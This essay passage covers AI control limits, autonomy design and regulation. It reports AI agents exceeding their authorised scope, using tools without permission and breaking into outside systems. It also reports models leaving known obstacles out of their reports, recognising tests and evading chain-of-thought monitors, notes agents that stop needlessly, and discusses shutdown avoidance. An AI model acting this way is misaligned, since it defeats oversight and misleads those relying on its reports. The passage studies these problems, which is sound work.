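Suppose six disturbances can affect a machine, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. A regulator with three responses can then produce the same outcome for at most three disturbances, one per response, so at least two outcomes (6/3) remain possible. Holding the machine to a single outcome would take six responses.

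The law concerns only the variety that affects the outcome people want to control, so it does not rule out controlling a system that can do far more things than people can respond to. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly distinguish controlling a system's output from controlling its inner state. They also discuss the good regulator theorem, under which the simplest optimal regulator of a system must behave like a model of that system. The theorem does not cover regulators that are merely good enough.

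Suppose an agent can issue any of 1,024 payment orders. A supervisor can prevent harmful payments by disconnecting the agent from the bank. This produces the same outcome for all 1,024 orders, so the law's assumption no longer holds, but it also stops the useful payments. To let only the useful payments through, the supervisor needs two responses, allow and block, and must choose correctly between them. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, compared with the ten bits needed to identify one of 1,024 equally likely orders.

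The supervisor therefore doesn't have to match the agent's complexity. Reaching the right verdict may still be difficult, especially if an order's effects depend on what the agent does later, and no method can certify every safe program. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby compares his law to the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion but has been of great value to engineers.

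### Giving up agency or generality

According to one informal argument, an AI system can excel at only two of generality, agency and alignment. Generality is competence in many fields, agency is selecting and pursuing goals, and alignment is acting as people want. A system that only answers questions can be general and aligned because it takes no actions. A self-driving car acts on its own but in a single field, where designers can specify and test its behaviour more thoroughly. A general agent has neither restriction, and nobody yet knows how to make one that people can trust with every kind of decision.

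Without agency, users have to carry out the system's answers themselves, which takes time. Without generality, customers need a separate system for each field, and people must handle problems that cross fields. The argument is about current methods, and its supporters accept that better ones might achieve all three properties. It is therefore a guess about today's Pareto frontier, and nobody has measured the three properties on a common scale.

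The restriction on agency is also easy to undo. A user can write a short program that prompts a model for the next step, carries it out and sends back the result. Together, the program and the unchanged model form an agent. Competing developers have an incentive to build such programs themselves, because customers will pay more for finished work than for instructions.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers should not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. They could still build a highly intelligent program for a narrow scientific problem, or a general assistant that works under close human direction. He expects such tools to provide most of the benefits people want from AI.

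Developers would lose the market for systems that can replace whole jobs. The public would lose any benefits that only such systems could provide, such as medical research that continues without waiting for people. Aguirre proposes legal limits on computing power and strict liability for the dangerous combination, rather than voluntary restraint, because a company that built such systems anyway could win customers from the rest. Limits on computing power could restrict how capable a model becomes, but they would not stop users from adding autonomy to a permitted model.

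*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system designed from the start to have no goals. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express uncertainty, so the system can give a probability instead of relying on one theory. It would help researchers understand the world but would not act in it.

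Researchers would still have to choose and run the experiments, which would slow their work. Even an honest question-answering system could become part of an agent if a user repeatedly asked it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and had a program carry out each answer. Developers would have to restrict access or screen questions to prevent this.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for other agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. Competition would be less of an obstacle to this use, because companies could keep selling agents. Users would lose only the actions that the guardrail blocked, including some harmless ones. But the guardrail must estimate harm accurately, even for actions planned by a more capable agent.

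### Certificates for limited autonomy

Developers can also limit an agent's autonomy without making the model less capable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from capability, and name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

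They illustrate the levels with an agent asked to investigate the economic effects of generative AI. The model, tools and request are the same at every level. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports when asked. At the second, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any time. At the third, the agent plans and does the work but consults the user about its direction. A highly capable agent can therefore have little autonomy, contrary to the chart in Yampolskiy's paper.

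Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates so that other developers and agents know how autonomously an agent behaves. A low level of autonomy mostly burdens users, who have to spend time directing or checking the agent. That time may be well spent where mistakes have serious consequences or where users want to practise a skill. Elsewhere, a competitor's agent that asks fewer questions will be more attractive, unless customers or regulators insist on a certificate.

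New tools could make a certificate misleading. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they say depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day unsupervised. If a user gives an agent access to a bank account, the agent can do much more damage, but its level of autonomy may stay the same. Their definition of a user also includes other AI systems, so an agent could have a low level of autonomy without any person checking its work.

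### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable public model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done and worse at staying within its authorised scope. It would continue without asking permission and sometimes used external tools when that might be unsafe.

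Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. This fits the claim that more useful agents are harder to control, but a simple calculation shows why the conflict need not be constant.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks and has permission to work around it in 80 of them. It exceeds its authority 20 times if it always continues, and stops needlessly 80 times if it always stops. If it can't tell the two kinds of task apart, it can reduce its violations to 2 only by stopping in 90 tasks, 72 of them needlessly. An agent that judges correctly in 90% of each kind of task also has 2 violations, but only 8 needless stops. Better judgment therefore allows the same control with fewer needless stops, though some conflict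 remains until the judgment is perfect.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends the model to be its most capable for complex professional projects.

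According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agents' work. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what it had done. The result is evidence that OpenAI could increase capability without the general regression seen in GPT-6.1, although honest reporting remained a problem. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its scores may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

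Some changes can reduce the delay caused by asking for permission. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions but to check before taking irreversible or destructive actions. This limits the extra autonomy to work where mistakes are easy to correct.

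### Agents that keep the goal and lose the limits

A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software that runs an agent may replace earlier parts with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the goal but leaves out limits on the agent's authority. In one task, the agent had to prepare to return a service to an earlier version, then wait for approval. The summary left out the need for approval, and the agent made the change without it.

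They ran 1,800 simulated tasks with five models in 16 areas of work, including email, refunds and databases. An unauthorised action counted as a violation only if it had an effect in the simulation. The agent always had an authorised way to proceed. The table gives results from the main experiment, with 300 runs in each row.

| Could the agent see its limits? | Was a forbidden action possible? | Runs with a violation |
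|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | Yes | 55.0% |

The zeros follow from the definition, because an agent cannot take an action that is unavailable. They still illustrate how a simple outside restriction can control an outcome without anyone understanding the model. Making the task more urgent had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49.3% to 60.7% when the limits were missing and a forbidden action was possible.

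Ying and colleagues then tested ten more areas of work under urgent conditions. Violations occurred in 62% of 250 runs when the limits were missing and in none of 250 runs when they were restored, although the forbidden actions were still possible. In four of these areas, they also tested the effect of summaries, and found violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none of 100 runs when it kept them.

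These failures are mostly repairable. The agent acts without approval because its summarised context no longer includes the requirement, not because it puts its goal above the limit. Developers can keep its permissions in a record that summarising doesn't change. The experimenters removed the limits deliberately, so the results don't show how often limits are lost in real use.

Agents crossed limits they could see in 28 runs (9.3%), and these runs are better evidence of a conflict between finishing the task and respecting limits. The counts for each task imply that all 28 came from one recovery task, in which agents were forbidden to reach an outside service. GPT-5.6 Luna crossed the visible limit in 8 of its 10 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 crossed it in all of theirs. This resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's use of external tools without permission.

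The other two models, HY4 Preview and GLM 5.3 Flash, never crossed the visible limit in that task, so the violations were not inevitable. But the study counts a run as safe whether the agent completes the task, reports that it is blocked or asks for help, so the violation rates do not show how much work the more cautious models left undone, which is the other half of the tradeoff Jain described.

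### How control could improve with capability

Yampolskiy's car example also supports the opposite view, that greater capability can improve control. A car needs little intelligence to stop at once, more to find a safe place to stop, and more still to infer why the passenger wants to stop. A more capable car therefore gives more useful control to a passenger who wants to stop safely. Likewise, an agent that understands its instructions well can recognise an unauthorised action that nobody thought to prohibit explicitly.

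Supervisors can also use capable AI to examine more actions than people could check, so the variety of their responses can grow along with the agent's. Even ordinary automation can speed up supervision. According to Mint, OpenAI's new monitoring system took less than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had got past its internet restrictions.

Developers can also choose how an AI system works, an advantage people lack when they try to control one another. Yampolskiy quotes Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who argue that greater intelligence is not a threat if a system strives only to help people achieve their goals. He also quotes Tobias Baumann, who points out that developers need only one of many approaches to succeed. A proof that control is impossible would have to cover every possible design, including those nobody has thought of yet.

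When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it claimed that capability and alignment had improved together, calling it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*). This is a company's description of its own product, but the theorems and experiments do not show that such a combination is impossible.

A model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but respected its limits less. An agent that preferred to keep running could use its understanding to avoid being shut down, as the shutdown theorems suggest. According to passages that thezvi quotes, in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

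Greater capability makes better control possible but does not guarantee it. OpenAI was able to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because testing revealed a problem before release. If models become better at recognising tests and evading monitors, developers will find such problems less reliably. Limits that the model cannot remove, such as withholding access to a tool, will then matter more.

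## What the results mean for law and policy

Legislators can impose limits that neither a model nor its developer can remove. But if they required the maximum of every desirable property, they could be demanding something no system can provide. Most existing rules avoid this by requiring an appropriate or acceptable level of each property, which leaves someone else to decide what that level is.

### The EU AI Act

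The EU AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The table shows how much *Article 9*, *Article 10*, *Article 14* and *Article 15* require, based on the European Commission's texts.

| Article | Subject | Required level |
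|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable" |
| 10 | Data and bias | "Appropriate measures" against bias; data free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| 14 | Human oversight | Measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate level" of each |

Article 9 also addresses conflicts between these requirements by obliging developers to consider how they interact and aim for "an appropriate balance". This makes it hard to defend a strict reading of wording in the article that sounds more absolute, such as the duty to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". Read alone, that duty might require a diagnostic system to refuse every difficult case, since refusing is always feasible.

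Developers must also test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds they defined in advance. This matters most when measures of the same property conflict. COMPAS, for example, passed a calibration test but had unequal error rates, so a developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could have picked the more favourable one.

The four articles do not name a fairness measure or set a numerical threshold. Harmonised standards may fill some of these gaps, and developers who follow them are presumed to comply. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* discusses the standards' role and calls for further guidance to keep the safeguards effective as technology changes.

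None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

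### American guidance and New York City's hiring law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics of a trustworthy system one by one is not enough, because "tradeoffs are usually involved". Some characteristics matter more than others in a given situation, so the framework leaves people to choose the metrics and exact thresholds.

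New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific about what to measure. Employers who use automated tools to replace or substantially assist human decisions on hiring or promotion must have the tools audited for bias and publish the results. CIO Dive reported that enforcement would begin on 5 July 2023. The audits use selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios, according to a guide by Employsome. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

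The law measures fairness by comparing selection rates between groups. This is one of several definitions of fairness that generally conflict when base rates differ between groups. It is practical because an employer rarely learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and so cannot calculate the error rates at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

A hiring tool can select people from two groups at different rates without making any mistakes. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 in the first and 35 in the second can do the job. A tool that selected exactly those people would have an impact ratio (the second group's selection rate divided by the first's) of 35/50, or 70%. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 80% is a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 80%, the employer would have to select five unqualified people from the second group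 or reject seven qualified people from the first.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to reach 80% or any other figure. The city's guidance says they need not act on an audit's result, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes.

The law remains in force, but a state audit in December 2025 found its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Employsome reports that the city has since promised more rigorous investigations that do not depend on complaints. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026), a guide to growing state and local oversight, cites both the law and the audit.

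### A rule-maker's choices

A rule-maker can set a minimum level for each property and let developers choose any system that meets every minimum, but this works only if such a system exists. In the robustness problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, no classifier can have 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 50% under attack, so no developer could obey a rule requiring both. A classifier that used only the strong feature could meet a 95% minimum for each. If the four-fifths rule were a strict minimum, employers in the hiring example could comply, but only by making mistakes about who is qualified.

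A law can also state which property to sacrifice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently accepts 10% of false matches, only 1% get past both. But if each also independently rejects 5% of true matches, the process loses 9.75% of them. The Act here puts protection against false identification ahead of speed and finding every suspect. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

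The Act also puts human control ahead of a system's judgment. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* notes that lawmakers made this choice despite doubts that people can properly oversee a machine more intelligent than they are.

Under New York State's amended Human Rights Law, as JD Supra describes it, a practice with a discriminatory effect must be consistent with business necessity, and there must be no less discriminatory practice that could serve the same need. An employer may therefore put a real business need ahead of equal outcomes, but must choose a tool on the Pareto frontier, where no other tool would meet the need equally well with a smaller effect on the disadvantaged group.

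Rule-makers can also narrow what a system may be used for. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will prohibit systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A filter cannot determine consent from an image, because the same image could be made with or without it. A developer can avoid having to judge consent by blocking all sexual images of real people, but this gives up some legitimate uses because it also blocks images whose subjects agreed.

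Rule-makers can sometimes change the assumption that causes a conflict. To detect bias, developers often need to know which groups people belong to, but privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. Orrick reports that the Omnibus widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. According to the commentary *Article 10*, the Act's new Article 4a allows this only where it is strictly necessary and no other data would do. Developers must restrict access to the data, must not share it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

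The change makes bias easier to measure but reduces privacy somewhat. It does not remove the conflict between fairness measures, because the theorems that establish the conflict hold even when everybody's group is known. Tiered access more directly changes an assumption of the theorem on public advice, which applies only if the AI cannot tell who is asking.

Finally, rule-makers can require developers to disclose the balance they chose. Article 15 requires them to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity too. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 99% on ordinary inputs to 19% under attack, a buyer should therefore learn both figures. The Act's Annex IV also requires developers to record decisions about tradeoffs between the Act's requirements in their technical documentation, which is mainly for regulators.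 Sahoo and colleagues want developers to state before training which property they have relaxed and to justify the choice ethically.

New York City's experience shows the limits of disclosure. A published impact ratio helps applicants only if the employer calculates it properly and somebody can act on it. A regulator can check the calculation, and an applicant might use the figures to support a claim under the state's discrimination law.

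### Giving up speed

None of the theorems includes speed of development among the conflicting properties. But developers can often make a model safer without making it less capable if they take longer, for example by testing it further or improving its training data. A company that delays when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage.

Imagine two companies whose models each need three more months of safety work. The table gives a company's profit, in arbitrary units, for each combination of choices.

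| Company's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 1 |
| Release now | 8 | 5 |

Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn 5 each, although each would earn 6 if both waited. These profits leave out any harm to the public. A fine of more than 4 for early release would make waiting better whatever the rival did. With a fine between 2 and 4, waiting would be better only for a company that expected its rival to wait too.

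In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that is far ahead can wait and still release first, so it loses less by pausing.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A company can admit evaluators without waiting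 for its rivals, but coordinating the pace of development requires their agreement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its work unilaterally. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it later stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After further incidents in September, it announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

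These pauses show that competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down alone. But they followed failures that had already affected other organisations. Continuing would have risked further incidents and damage to OpenAI's reputation, and the simple example leaves out those risks. They are easier to ignore before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI also kept the power to decide when its safeguards were good enough. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

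On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so companies face no fine for breaking it. Auditors could still help if they revealed when a company cut its safety work short, because a company can promise to wait as long as its rivals do only if it can check that they are waiting. But an agreement about auditors and internal controls does not itself commit any company to wait.

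A binding minimum for safety work would remove the disadvantage of waiting, but only in relation to competitors that the law also covers.

### Excuses and impossible demands

People can misuse an impossibility theorem to defend weak safeguards by arguing that perfect ones cannot exist. They can also demand a perfect guarantee, or call for a ban because nobody can provide one. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue against both responses in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*.

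A guard is a program that checks a language model's outputs and blocks those that break a policy. If the model can produce any string of text, a guard that makes no mistakes exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always tell whether an output breaks it. This follows because a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections.

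A perfect guard exists for a ban on particular phrases because such a ban is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable, by the same reasoning as in Rice's theorem.

This result does not excuse a guard that often fails, because it counts possible outputs without regard to how often each occurs. For example, a guard could store the correct verdict for every output on a finite list that covers more than 99.9% of what a model produces, and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and would block a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Finding the correct verdicts may be difficult, and no single algorithm can do it for every list. But the theorem sets no minimum average error that a company could claim as unavoidable. It also does not apply to a model with a fixed limit on output length.

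The theorem counts against a law that requires a general-purpose model to produce every harmless program and no harmful ones. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing such a requirement with a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker.

A guard with a low average error rate can still allow large losses from attackers. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the guard a fifth of the time, and each success does €1 million of damage, the expected loss is €200 per use. This loss is possible even if the guard almost never makes mistakes in ordinary use.

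For some purposes, a law can require exact control by regulating an AI system's actions instead of its text. For example, a monitor that checks every payment before it goes through can block any that lacks approval.

Amer and colleagues also warn that a stricter guard is not automatically safer. A security tool that blocks too much might withhold an unfamiliar idea that someone needs to recognise a flaw. They raise this as a possibility, not as a finding about any existing filter. Still, regulators have reason to ask what a restriction will prevent people from learning, as well as what harm it will stop.

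### Limits as design rules

In a doctoral thesis, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, proposes turning impossibility results into design specifications. A result qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- Designers can calculate where the limit lies from things they can observe.
- Crossing the limit reduces performance by a known amount.
- The result leads to a practical rule for what to do at the limit.

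Guo's main example is the number of reasoning steps a language model can take before its accuracy collapses, estimated at 19 to 31 across twelve model designs. A model can reason alone up to its limit. Designers should add repeated checks for problems that need up to twice that many steps, and hand longer problems to a conventional planning program or another tool.

The thesis applies this approach to an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation. If an answer takes 12 steps and each has a 3% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. Repeated checking should reduce this to 3.2% if errors are independent. The measured rate was 4.7%, and Guo attributes the difference to errors that were not independent. A system predicted to meet a legal limit of 4% could therefore exceed it in practice, so a regulator should base such a limit on measured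 errors.

Some fundamental limits of AI are not design rules, contrary to Guo's claim that all of them are. Chouldechova's equation meets the first two conditions, because it uses measurable base rates and gives the exact difference in error rates. But a court cannot use it to decide whether to prefer equal error rates or equally reliable labels. Once lawmakers have chosen between these, they can use the equation to check whether their other requirements are achievable.

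Other theorems, such as those on language generation and on guards, give lawmakers a reason not to require perfection, but no figure for the error rate they should allow. Even Guo's estimates come from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, so a regulator would need new measurements for current systems.

### Responsibility for the choice

Amer and colleagues argue that no one is relieved of responsibility because perfect safeguards were promised or because they are impossible to provide. They want anyone who proposes a system or a restriction to state exactly what they guarantee, and to separate what they have proved from what they have measured or only expect. Proposers must also identify people who can challenge the result, change the policy or suspend the system.

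A person in charge of approvals needs the information, time and authority to refuse. Article 14 covers part of this by requiring that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it, but it does not mention time. Someone who must review 960 decisions in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, and may approve a harmful one without a real chance to notice the problem. Amer and colleagues hold the developer and the organisation using the system answerable for such an arrangement, even if the reviewer gave the final approval.

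A company that must choose between conflicting properties can cite a theorem to explain why it had to give something up, but it still has to justify what it gave up, how much, and who bears the consequences. With unequal base rates and imperfect predictions, COMPAS could not have had both equal error rates and equally reliable labels. That does not explain why its error rates differed by as much as they did, or why defendants who would not reoffend should be the ones harmed.
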